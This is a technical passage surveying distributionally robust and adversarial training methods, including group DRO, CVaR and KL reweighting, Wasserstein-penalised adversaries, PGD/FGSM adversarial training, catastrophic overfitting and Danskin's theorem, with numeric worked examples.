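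Sharpness-aware minimisation is meant to flatten the loss. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In a test of transfer from artworks to clip art, applying the method only to the loss on labelled data raised accuracy from 54.3% to 55.7%. Applying it only to the domain classifier's loss lowered accuracy to 51.0%, and applying it to both gave 54.9%.

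Smoothing the domain classifier's loss with sharpness-aware minimisation makes the classifier worse at detecting the remaining differences between domains, so the feature extractor gets a poorer signal about what to remove. Rangwani and colleagues showed that a smoothed ascent step can gain less than an ordinary one, and in their runs the smoothed classifier was worse at telling the domains apart. This is consistent with the success of gradient penalties in GANs, which make the discriminator's output change little as its input image changes, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation seeks a region of weights in which the loss changes little.

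Smoothing only the labelled loss improved CDAN's average on Office-Home from 68.4% to 69.5% with a convolutional network and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer. In a comparison on four of the pairs, it reached 61.6%, compared with 60.4% for SWAD, a weight-averaging method, and 59.7% for sharpness-aware minimisation not restricted to the labelled loss. The paper reports a baseline of 59.2%, but the baseline's four scores average 59.8%. Against that average, the unrestricted version did not help, and the restricted version gained 1.8 points rather than the reported 2.4.

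Acuna and colleagues also found Adam the least stable optimiser, diverging on the digits at step sizes above 0.001. They attribute such failures to rotation between the players, while Rangwani and colleagues attribute them to sharp curvature in the labelled loss. Both could contribute. In the Jacobian test, stronger rotation always lowers the largest allowed step. Greater curvature lowers it where the pull is stronger than the rotation and raises it where the rotation is stronger. Neither paper varies rotation or curvature while holding the other fixed.

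## Adversaries that reweight the training data

The most stable adversary to train against changes only the weight of each training example, leaving the images and labels as they are. Training against it usually converges, but often to much the same network as ordinary training.

### The objectives

Suppose the training data fall into m groups, such as hospitals, and L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. The adversary chooses weights q₁ to q_m, none of them negative, that sum to 1:

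min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

Each q describes a population with a different mix of groups. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the adversary can always maximize the loss by putting all the weight on one group. Φ(θ) is therefore the highest loss on any group, and minimizing it is called group DRO. By choosing the groups, the developer decides which shifts to prepare for. For example, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups clinical data by the combination of tests each patient had, because the share of patients with each combination may change as clinical practice changes.

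Without groups, the adversary gives each of the N training examples its own weight rᵢ and maximises

(1/N) Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), with rᵢ ≥ 0, (1/N) Σ rᵢ = 1 and (1/N) Σ f(rᵢ) ≤ δ

The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the last condition limits how far the weights can move from 1. Setting f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which makes the worst-case weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/γ), where γ is the number that makes the divergence equal to δ.

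Another common rule only caps each weight at 1/α. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until it has no weight left, so Φ(θ) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. Statisticians call this the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With ten patches and α = 0.2, it is the mean of the two highest losses.

In all these cases, as in the stain game with mixtures, the expected loss is linear in the weights. The set of allowed weights is also convex, so the inner maximisation is concave and every local maximum is global. With a deep network, only the learner's minimisation is hard.

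### Group DRO step by step

The standard algorithm comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In its full-batch form, each round has three steps:

1. Measure the loss L_g on every group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(νL_g), where ν is the adversary's step size, and divide by the total so that the weights again sum to 1.
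3. Take a gradient step for the learner on the weighted loss.

The practical version estimates these quantities from small batches and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Here are two rounds with ν = 1 and invented losses for three hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
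| Weight after round 1 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.500 |
| Loss in round 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.547 |

In round 1, hospital C's weight rises to one half, so its slides count for more in the learner's update. C's loss then falls to 0.6, while the other two hospitals' losses rise slightly. In round 2, B loses weight even though its loss went up, because a group gains weight only if its loss exceeds roughly the weighted average, here about 0.51. The weights stop changing when all groups with nonzero weight have the same loss.

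Each weight depends on the group's total loss since the start, so a group that was hard early on keeps a high weight for a while after its loss falls. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the worst group at each round without carrying over earlier weights. Sagawa and colleagues found this algorithm unstable in some settings, much as the players in the stain game jump between the ends of the scale when they make best replies.

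By the regret argument, if the losses are convex and bounded, the worst-group loss of the averaged learner approaches the best possible value at a rate of m/√T over T steps, up to a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of groups, m, may therefore require about four times as many steps. Neural networks have no such guarantee.

The step size ν affects how quickly the weights concentrate. With ν = 10, hospital C would have 99.7% of the weight after one round, and with ν = 0.01 it would have 33.5%. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which uses a related update, reports that a large step makes the weights collapse onto a few groups, while a small one leaves them nearly uniform, so the training is close to ordinary training. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a similar collapse onto a single hard group when the adversary's step size is high and the dataset is small. One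 of its groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training samples.

Its remedy is a KL penalty that pulls the weights towards uniform. If the losses in the example stayed at 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, the plain update with ν = 1 would raise C's weight to 99.7% after ten rounds. A KL penalty of strength 1 would hold it at 50%, however long the losses stayed the same. The penalty makes the adversary's objective strongly concave, but the learner no longer minimises the loss on the worst group alone.

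### A game whose weights settled

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives a recent example of a stable training run. It combined frozen generative models, each trained on one data source, through a smaller network called a gate, which sets how much each model contributes to the probability of a sequence. The gate was trained against an adversary that chose the mixture of sources.

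They first had to change the adversary's payoff, because the theory requires it to be concave in the mixture weights. The natural choice, the KL divergence between the mixed data and the combined model, is convex in the weights, so it is largest when one source has all the weight. They replaced it with the weighted average of the divergences for the separate sources, which is linear in the weights and has the same worst case.

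In a synthetic test by Cortes and colleagues, one source produced sequences that count up by one from a random start and the other produced sequences that count down. The adversary's weights quickly settled at about 0.5 each, without the oscillation typical of adversarial training. The researchers say this is probably because the inner problem, finding the worst weights, is convex.

That can be only part of the explanation. The game xy is linear in each player's variable, and plain GDA spirals outwards on it, so something else must have damped the motion. Curvature on the gate's side is one candidate. The two sources are also symmetric, which makes equal weights the obvious equilibrium, and one hard and one easy source would provide a better test of stability. The paper's convergence theorem covers the averaged gate in a convex problem, and Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that it does not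 cover a neural gate.

On every test mixture tried, the gate had a lower loss than single models trained on an equal mixture. When the test mixture was fairly even, it also beat single models retrained on exactly that mixture. But the adversary also settled on the equal mixture, so the gain probably comes from keeping the two models separate rather than from the adversary.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

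Min-max training can converge to the solution of its game and still return the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for adversaries that reweight individual examples under a divergence limit.

The argument is shortest for CVaR. What counts for a classifier in use is its error rate, so the loss on each example is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Suppose a share e of the examples is wrong. If e is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of errors and its average loss is 1. Otherwise it contains all the errors, and its average loss is e/α. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, state this as

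CVaR = min{1, e/α}

With α = 0.2, the adversary raises error rates of 5% and 10% to 25% and 50%. It never changes how the classifiers rank, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

The same holds for the KL divergence. With δ = 0.5, the adversary can raise an error rate of 5% to about 38% and one of 10% to about 50%. The result depends only on the number of mistakes, because all mistakes count equally.

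Training uses a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, and the adversary does change training with such a loss. Hu and colleagues showed that any stationary point of the adversarial objective for a network with a single output is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on badly misclassified examples. The KL adversary multiplies the gradient of each example's loss ℓ by a factor proportional to exp(ℓ/γ). The product is proportional to the gradient of exp(ℓ/γ), so exp(ℓ/γ) is the steeper loss. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one. With γ = 1, the steeper loss is then 1 + e⁻ᵗ, the exponential loss plus a constant.

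Minimising the exponential loss is another way to look for the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution. It is also more sensitive to outliers, such as a mislabelled patch, because the adversary gives them the most weight.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues proposed making the adversary reweight whole groups that the developer has specified. Two classifiers might both have an average error of 10% over three equally large hospitals, one with 10% at each hospital and the other with 2%, 8% and 20%. They score equally against an adversary that reweights single examples, but the second scores worse against one that reweights hospitals.

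The test used linear models, with the two classes as the groups. On the Adult dataset, the error under the worst allowed change in class frequencies was 30.4% for both ordinary training and the example-level adversary, and 19.1% for the group-level adversary. However, the group-level adversary raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

The negative result assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. *Boosted CVaR Classification* drops this assumption by choosing at random among several models for each prediction. If five models are each 90% accurate and no two get the same example wrong, the expected loss on the worst tenth of the data is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single 90% accurate model.

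### When a large network fits every group

Reweighting groups is useful only while some group still has nonzero loss. A large network can classify every training example correctly and push its loss to almost zero in all groups. The factors exp(νL_g) are then all close to 1, so the weights barely change. At exactly zero loss, the network and the group weights form a true saddle point, because reweighting can't raise the loss and the learner can't reduce it further. A network that reaches zero loss by ordinary training also satisfies this condition, so the min-max objective doesn't distinguish it from a robust one.

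Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the network judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually go with a contradiction. The groups are combinations of label and cue. These are the accuracies on the worst group in the test data, in per cent:

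| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard regularisation | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard regularisation | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | not reported |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | not reported |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

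With standard regularisation, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO then gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds despite fitting the training data perfectly. The saddle-point argument does not explain this exception.

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It kept the networks from fitting all the training data. With ordinary training, they fit the small groups poorly, reaching only 35.7% training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty didn't.

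Some of the gaps in the table overstate group DRO's advantage, because strong regularisation made ordinary training worse. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% on the three datasets, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ordinary training. Part of group DRO's Waterbirds score came from a correction for overfitting, which adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples and so gives small groups more weight. The tuning required validation data with group labels.

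Instead of training against an adversary, a developer could fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. This came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0%) and CelebA (83.3%), but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, less than ordinary training. If the loss is convex, there is always some fixed weighting that gives a robust learner. Sagawa and colleagues gave an example with a nonconvex loss and two data points in which no fixed weighting does. The robust choice has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a choice with a worst-case loss of 1.

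*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights stop mattering. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) Consider a linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples: input (1, 0, 0) with target 1, and input (0, 1, 1) with target 2. The gradient of the squared loss on an example is a multiple of its input, so the parameters have the form (a, b, b) whatever weights the adversary chooses. Only (1, 1, 1) has this form and fits both examples. Other solutions exist, such as (1, 2, 0), but no reweighting can reach them from zero, because the weights change only the path and speed of training within this form.

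The proof covers any reweighting scheme whose weights converge to positive values, and it extends to very wide networks trained with the squared loss. Weak regularisation does not change the outcome. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by order √ε, so regularisation must noticeably worsen the training fit before the weights matter. This agrees with the strong penalties in the table. The theorem assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it does not rule out gains from early stopping. But the paper adds that large comparisons on realistic shifts, including WILDS, mostly found no improvement from these methods, even with early stopping.

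More recent papers mostly accept this diagnosis. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on toy data and CIFAR-10 photographs, found that weights have a clear effect early in training but that the effect then fades. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a classifier can have a low training loss on small groups and still be as biased as an ordinary one. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) keeps an adversary that chooses class frequencies but changes the learner's loss function instead of multiplying it by weights. It reports better accuracy on the worst classes and argues that ordinary weighting damages the features a network learns.

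Reweighting can have more effect when the learner cannot fit all the training data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts a language model's training prompts into bins by difficulty and lets an adversary scale up the updates from bins with a high recent loss. The adversary uses each bin's average loss, so a bin does not gain weight just for containing many prompts. As long as some prompts remain unsolved, the losses don't all vanish, and the weights can continue to influence the learner.

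Theory for nonconvex learners still deals with much smaller models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves an error guarantee for a game of this kind when the learner is a single neuron, even with arbitrary labels.

### Inputs that no weight can supply

A reweighting adversary can use only the images in the training set, and neither regularisation nor a better algorithm can change this. Formally, every distribution in the ambiguity set must have its support (the region where data can occur) within that of the training distribution. Wen and Yang point out that this applies to the whole family of divergences that includes KL. It applies even to a generative model under such a KL limit, as in the work of Michel and colleagues, because placing any probability on inputs outside the training support makes the divergence infinite.

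In the stain game, suppose the training slides have stains between 0.3 and 0.6. The game settles at its exact solution, with half the reweighting adversary's weight on each end of this range and the learner at 0.45, where its worst loss on the training stains is 0.0225. At a new hospital with the darkest stain, 1, the same learner has a loss of about 0.30, more than thirteen times as high. No choice of weights could have revealed this loss, because none of the training slides has a stain above 0.6.

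A developer can widen the support of the training data by collecting slides from more hospitals or adding recoloured copies of existing slides, and the adversary can then weight those too. But the developer has to choose the recolourings in advance, whereas an adversary that can alter the images can search for harmful ones.

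## Adversaries that alter existing examples

An adversary that alters images starts from a training image and searches nearby for one with a higher loss. How the developer defines "nearby" determines whether this search has one answer, several or none, and therefore which convergence guarantees apply.

### Moving data at a cost

A transport plan is a rule for turning a distribution P into a distribution Q. It sets how much of the probability at each point x of P moves to each point v of Q. The squared Wasserstein distance W²(P, Q) is the smallest average squared distance moved, taken over all transport plans.

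Suppose half the training slides have a stain of 0.2 and half have 0.4, while a new hospital's slides are split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. One plan for making the training slides match the new ones darkens every slide by 0.2, so the mean squared change is 0.2² = 0.04. Another leaves the 0.4 slides alone and darkens the rest from 0.2 to 0.6, so the mean squared change is 0.4²/2 = 0.08. The first plan has the smallest mean squared change possible, so the distance is √0.04 = 0.2.

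In the penalised version of the game, the adversary maximises

E_Q[ℓ(θ; v)] − W²(P, Q)/(2λ)

over all distributions Q. This problem splits into a separate search for each training example:

1. Let the adversary choose the transport plan as well as Q. This changes nothing, because an expensive plan only lowers its payoff.
2. A plan has to start from P but can send each x anywhere, so the choice for one example does not restrict the choice for another.
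3. The adversary therefore does best by sending each x to the point v where the loss, minus the cost of the move, is highest.

The worst-case loss is then an average over the training distribution:

Φ(θ) = E_P[φ(θ; x)], where φ(θ; x) = max over v of ℓ(θ; v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2λ)

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) turned this formula into a training algorithm. For each training image, the adversary searches for v with 15 steps of gradient ascent, and the learner then takes a gradient step on the loss at v. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary can alter only the image.

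### When the worst case is unique

Whether gradient ascent finds the best v depends on curvature. Take a fixed learner whose loss at a data point v is v², like a learner in the stain game with θ = 0, and let v be any number. The adversary maximises

v² − (v − x)²/(2λ)

The loss curves upwards and the penalty curves downwards, and the second derivative of the whole is 2 − 1/λ.

With λ = 0.25, the objective is v² − 2(v − x)². It is concave, and its slope, 2v − 4(v − x), is zero only at v = 2x, so the worst case is unique and the adversary doubles every data point. With λ = 1, the objective is v² − ½(v − x)², which curves upwards and grows without limit as v moves away from x, so there is no worst case.

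The change happens at λ = 1/2. Below that value, the answer is v = x/(1 − 2λ), which becomes very sensitive to λ near 1/2. For example, v is 5x at λ = 0.4 and 50x at λ = 0.49.

The same reasoning applies to any loss whose gradient changes at most L times as fast as v. If λ is below 1/L, the adversary's objective is strongly concave, so gradient ascent quickly finds the single worst case and the convergence rates for strongly concave adversaries apply.

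For most classifiers, this condition also keeps the shifts small. At the maximum the gradient of the objective is zero, so v − x equals λ times the gradient of the loss at v. If that gradient is never longer than G, no example moves further than λG, which is less than G/L. (The loss v² escapes this bound because its slope has no upper limit.)

A logistic classifier with a single input and weight w shows how tight the bound is. Its loss has a slope of at most |w| and a curvature of at most w²/4, so the condition requires λ < 4/w². Under this condition, the adversary lowers the log-odds of the correct label by less than 4. The adversary hardly changes patches that the learner classifies correctly with high confidence, because the loss is almost flat there. The same flatness stalls a generator when the learner is confident.

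### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues proved that, within this range, training approaches a stationary point of Φ at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a nonconvex loss. If ascent stops short of the worst case, the resulting error keeps the gradient from shrinking below a certain size, however long training continues. This minimum size grows as λ approaches 1/L.

The penalty also gives a bound on the loss under distribution shift. By the definition of Φ, no distribution Q can give the adversary a penalised payoff above Φ(θ). So for every Q within a distance ε of P,

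E_Q[ℓ(θ; v)] ≤ Φ(θ) + ε²/(2λ)

In the example with the loss v², suppose the average of x² over the training distribution is 1. With λ = 0.25, Φ is 2 and the bound is 2 + 2ε², while the true worst case is (1 + ε)².

| Distance ε | Bound | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |

The bound is exact at ε = 1, which is how far the adversary moves the data at this λ. With real data, the developer must estimate Φ from n training examples, which adds an error term of order 1/√n. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large to use where security is critical. The bound also requires the true maximum for each example, because a search that stops early underestimates Φ.

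Networks with ReLU activations do not meet the smoothness condition, and finding their worst-case inputs is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth activation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they chose a penalty that made the adversary's objective strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The network kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test digits. It resisted small attacks better than networks trained by three rival methods, but did worse than they did against large attacks. Sinha and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic when λ is large.

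In their 2025 work on worst-case generation, Cheng and colleagues try to handle large λ as well as small. Their method keeps an altered copy of each training example instead of restarting the search at every step, and it updates the copies and the learner by GDA. They prove that it finds an approximate stationary point within order 1/ε² steps, where ε is the accuracy, for both small and large λ. The proof requires conditions that differ between versions of the method.

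Past the concavity limit, a stationary point may be far from the worst case. In the example with λ = 1, the only stationary point is v = −x, which minimizes the adversary's objective.

### Invented domains

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much two hospitals' images differ. A stain that slightly changes every colour value moves an image a long way in pixel space, even though a pathologist would read it the same way. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong et al., 2018) therefore measures changes to an image in the learner's feature space. The penalty for changing an image from x to v is ½‖g(v) − g(x)‖², where g(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The adversary can change the pixels by any amount, as long as the features stay fairly close.

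This penalty depends on how similar two examples are in the learner's own features. If the tumour network's features already change a lot with the stain, a recoloured patch counts as distant, and the penalty makes the adversary less likely to recolour patches, even though recolouring would expose the weakness.

The algorithm alternates between training the learner and adding altered examples to the dataset. In each round of the digit experiments, the learner took 100 gradient steps on the current dataset. The adversary then altered a sample of images with 15 ascent steps each and added the results to the dataset as an invented domain. After K rounds, the learner trained on the full dataset.

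Each round can start from images altered in earlier rounds, so small changes accumulate. In the example with λ = 0.25 and a fixed learner, three rounds would take x to 2x, 4x and 8x, while each search remained concave. Keeping the old images also stops the learner from forgetting one kind of shift when the adversary switches to another. However, the learner now minimises its average loss on the accumulated data instead of the min-max objective, so the guarantee for the penalised game no longer applies. Volpi and colleagues call the procedure heuristic.

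They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit datasets. Accuracy improved on house numbers (SVHN), synthetic digits (SYN) and MNIST digits with altered colours and backgrounds (MNIST-M). With two rounds, it improved on these three datasets at every penalty strength they tried, which is useful because a developer without data from the new domain cannot tune the penalty. The feature-space cost worked better than the pixel-space cost, and more rounds generally helped.

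Accuracy fell on USPS, a dataset of postal digits that closely resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues explain that the adversary searches for hard images far from the training data and does not explore the region near it. They also trained seven models with different penalties and used the most confident model for each test image. This raised accuracy in several tests, but not on USPS.

A second experiment used SYNTHIA, a dataset of computer-generated street scenes, to train networks that label every pixel. Each network was trained on one setting in one condition, such as a highway in fog, and tested on other settings. The method mostly beat ordinary training, and the gain was statistically significant whenever the training scenes were at night. Ordinary training on those night scenes had left networks strongly biased towards dark scenery. Cheng and colleagues note that later methods use GANs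 or diffusion models to define the allowed changes, so that the altered images keep a recognisable meaning.

### A fixed limit for every example

The most common form of adversarial training has no penalty. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the adversary add any perturbation δ up to a fixed size:

min over θ of E_P[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

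The limit usually applies to each colour value separately. A typical ε is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If a new stain changes colour values by a tenth of the range, the change is about three times this limit. The method was designed to resist deliberate tampering that people would barely notice, and its ambiguity set contains few of the shifts between hospitals.

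The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image in a direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it crosses the limit. The limit guarantees that a worst case exists, but without the penalty the adversary's objective need not be concave.

If the loss is again v², with x = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, then v can lie between −0.4 and 0.6. The worst case is v = 0.6, where the loss is 0.36. But gradient ascent from any negative starting point ends at −0.4, where the loss is only 0.16, and a uniformly random starting point is negative 40% of the time. At x = 0, both ends give the maximum loss, so the worst case is not unique.

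*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the quality of this search directly affects how robust the classifier becomes. A better search takes more computation. Training with ten attack steps per batch takes about ten times as much as usual, so many developers have tried using a single step.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss at the original image. This is the worst case if the loss is linear within the limit. Training against FGSM can go well for many epochs (passes through the data) and then suddenly fail, leaving a network that still resists FGSM but almost no multi-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

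A one-dimensional picture shows how a network can resist one attack and not the other. Suppose that at a distance t along the FGSM direction the loss is

4(t/ε)(1 − t/ε)

The loss is 0 at the original image, 1 halfway to the limit ε, and 0 again at the limit. FGSM follows the upward slope at the original image and jumps straight to ε, where the loss is 0. An attack with smaller steps finds the peak halfway. The learner has nothing to correct on the FGSM images, so training continues with a low loss while Φ is high.

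Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event in detail on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one epoch, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. Saving the weights every 100 batches in a repeat run showed the start of the collapse:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
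| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The last row measures how closely the single-step attack still points towards the worst case. In runs measured more often, this value declined over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, so it gives a short warning that measuring once per epoch would miss. A weak multi-step attack cannot replace this measure, because accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

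An exponential moving average of the weights kept its robustness at 44 to 46% throughout this window. Pan measured robustness and training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77% along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5%. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore has almost no tendency to bring the weights back. In terms of the stain game, the run looks settled because the adversary has become too weak to disturb it.

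To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their moving average whenever accuracy on held-out images attacked with PGD drops by more than a threshold. He combined this with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it.

Under AutoAttack, a demanding set of standard attacks, the final accuracy was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result was 0.25 percentage points higher than that of a multi-step method that took about twice as much computation. These were the best results Pan knew of for fast methods, but the models still misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 images and almost three-quarters of the CIFAR-100 images.

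Pan's explanation fits the remedy less well than these results suggest. He argues that the weights drift randomly in directions that barely affect the training loss, so averaging cancels the drift. But the detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, where he says the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too. Resetting fails in that setting and works only when combined with the added penalties.

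Other researchers propose a different cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, shortly before the collapse, the attack starts to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. This would happen if the curve in the one-dimensional picture dipped below its starting value at ε. Penalizing these abnormal examples prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

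*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a fixed response from a network. On this view, the network learns to recognise the attack's perturbation as a trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network suddenly and almost completely loses features shared by several classes, whereas in robust overfitting, robustness on test data declines gradually. These accounts describe different symptoms and could all be true of the same event.

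*SORA* (2026) surveys the remedies. The oldest starts the single step from a random point near the image. Others use larger random noise, adapt the step size to each image, or start from perturbations found earlier in training. Each makes it harder for the network to fit one predictable perturbation.

Multi-step training can also produce a network that seems more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied TRADES, a popular method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Some runs scored far better under PGD than under AutoAttack, possibly because the network's gradients had stopped pointing towards image changes that cause errors. This gap was more likely with small batches, a large learning rate, many classes or a low weight on robustness.

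### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

The learner should descend Φ, but it uses the gradient of the ordinary loss at the image the adversary found. Even if the attack is perfect, this substitution needs justification, and the usual one is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

Write Φ(θ) as the maximum of L(θ, δ) over δ in a compact set, and let S*(θ) be the set of all δ that reach this maximum. If L and its gradient in θ are continuous, the rate at which Φ changes when θ moves in a direction u is

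max over δ in S*(θ) of u · ∇θ L(θ, δ)

When the worst case δ* is unique, the directional derivative of Φ along u is u · ∇θ L(θ, δ*), so the gradient of L at the worst-case image is the gradient of Φ. Madry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a step against the gradient at any worst case, unique or not, lowers Φ if that gradient is nonzero.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that a step against the loss gradient at a worst-case perturbation can increase the worst-case loss. For example, let L(θ, δ) = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is Φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst case, including δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. A step of size η against this gradient takes θ to −η and raises Φ from 0 to η, however small η is.

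In that example the learner is already at the minimum, so no step could have helped. The same failure can occur where improvement is possible. Suppose the current weights (a, b) are (0, 0), and an image has two equally harmful alterations whose losses near those weights are 2a + b and −2a + b, plus a shared constant. Their gradients are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A step against the first gradient moves the weights to (−2η, −η), which lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by 3η. Φ is the larger of the two losses, so it rises by 3η. A step against the average gradient, (0, 1), lowers both losses by η.

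Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), the correction that Latorre and colleagues proposed, generalises this average. It finds several adversarial versions of each image and combines their gradients with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The weights that give the steepest descent are those that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If its shortest possible length is zero, no direction lowers all the worst losses. This happens in the stain game at θ = 1/2, where the palest and darkest stains give gradients of 1 and −1. DDi correctly stays there, while a learner that used only the darkest stain would move away.

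Ties between worst cases may be common in practice. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Volkan Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, shows that attacks on the same image from different random starts end at clearly different perturbations with similar, high losses. However, similar losses need not be equal, and if the worst case is unique, a small enough step does lower Φ.

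Training can still succeed even if some steps raise Φ. In the example with two alterations, the second now has the higher loss, so the next step uses its gradient and moves the weights to (0, −2η). Both losses are then 2η below their starting values. The regret argument for convex losses does not require each step to lower Φ, so average convergence still holds in that case.

The experiments are consistent with a real but limited effect. On CIFAR-10, training with DDi gained robustness faster early on and was more stable than training with PGD. But Latorre and colleagues report that PGD did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs. Current theory does not explain why. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version of DDi for language tasks.

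Danskin's theorem also requires an exact maximum, which PGD does not guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but notes that the training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient is zero at a point that is not the maximum, so the learner stops even though it could still improve.

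### Two players with different objectives

Another objection concerns the loss. Both players use the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is a smooth substitute for the classification error, which is 0 or 1 for each image. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution suits the learner but not the adversary. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so the learner pushes the error down by lowering it, but the adversary can raise it without causing any error.

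Suppose there are three classes and the adversary can reach two versions of an image:

| | Correct class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Right |
| Version B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An adversary that maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which the network classifies correctly, and misses the error at B.

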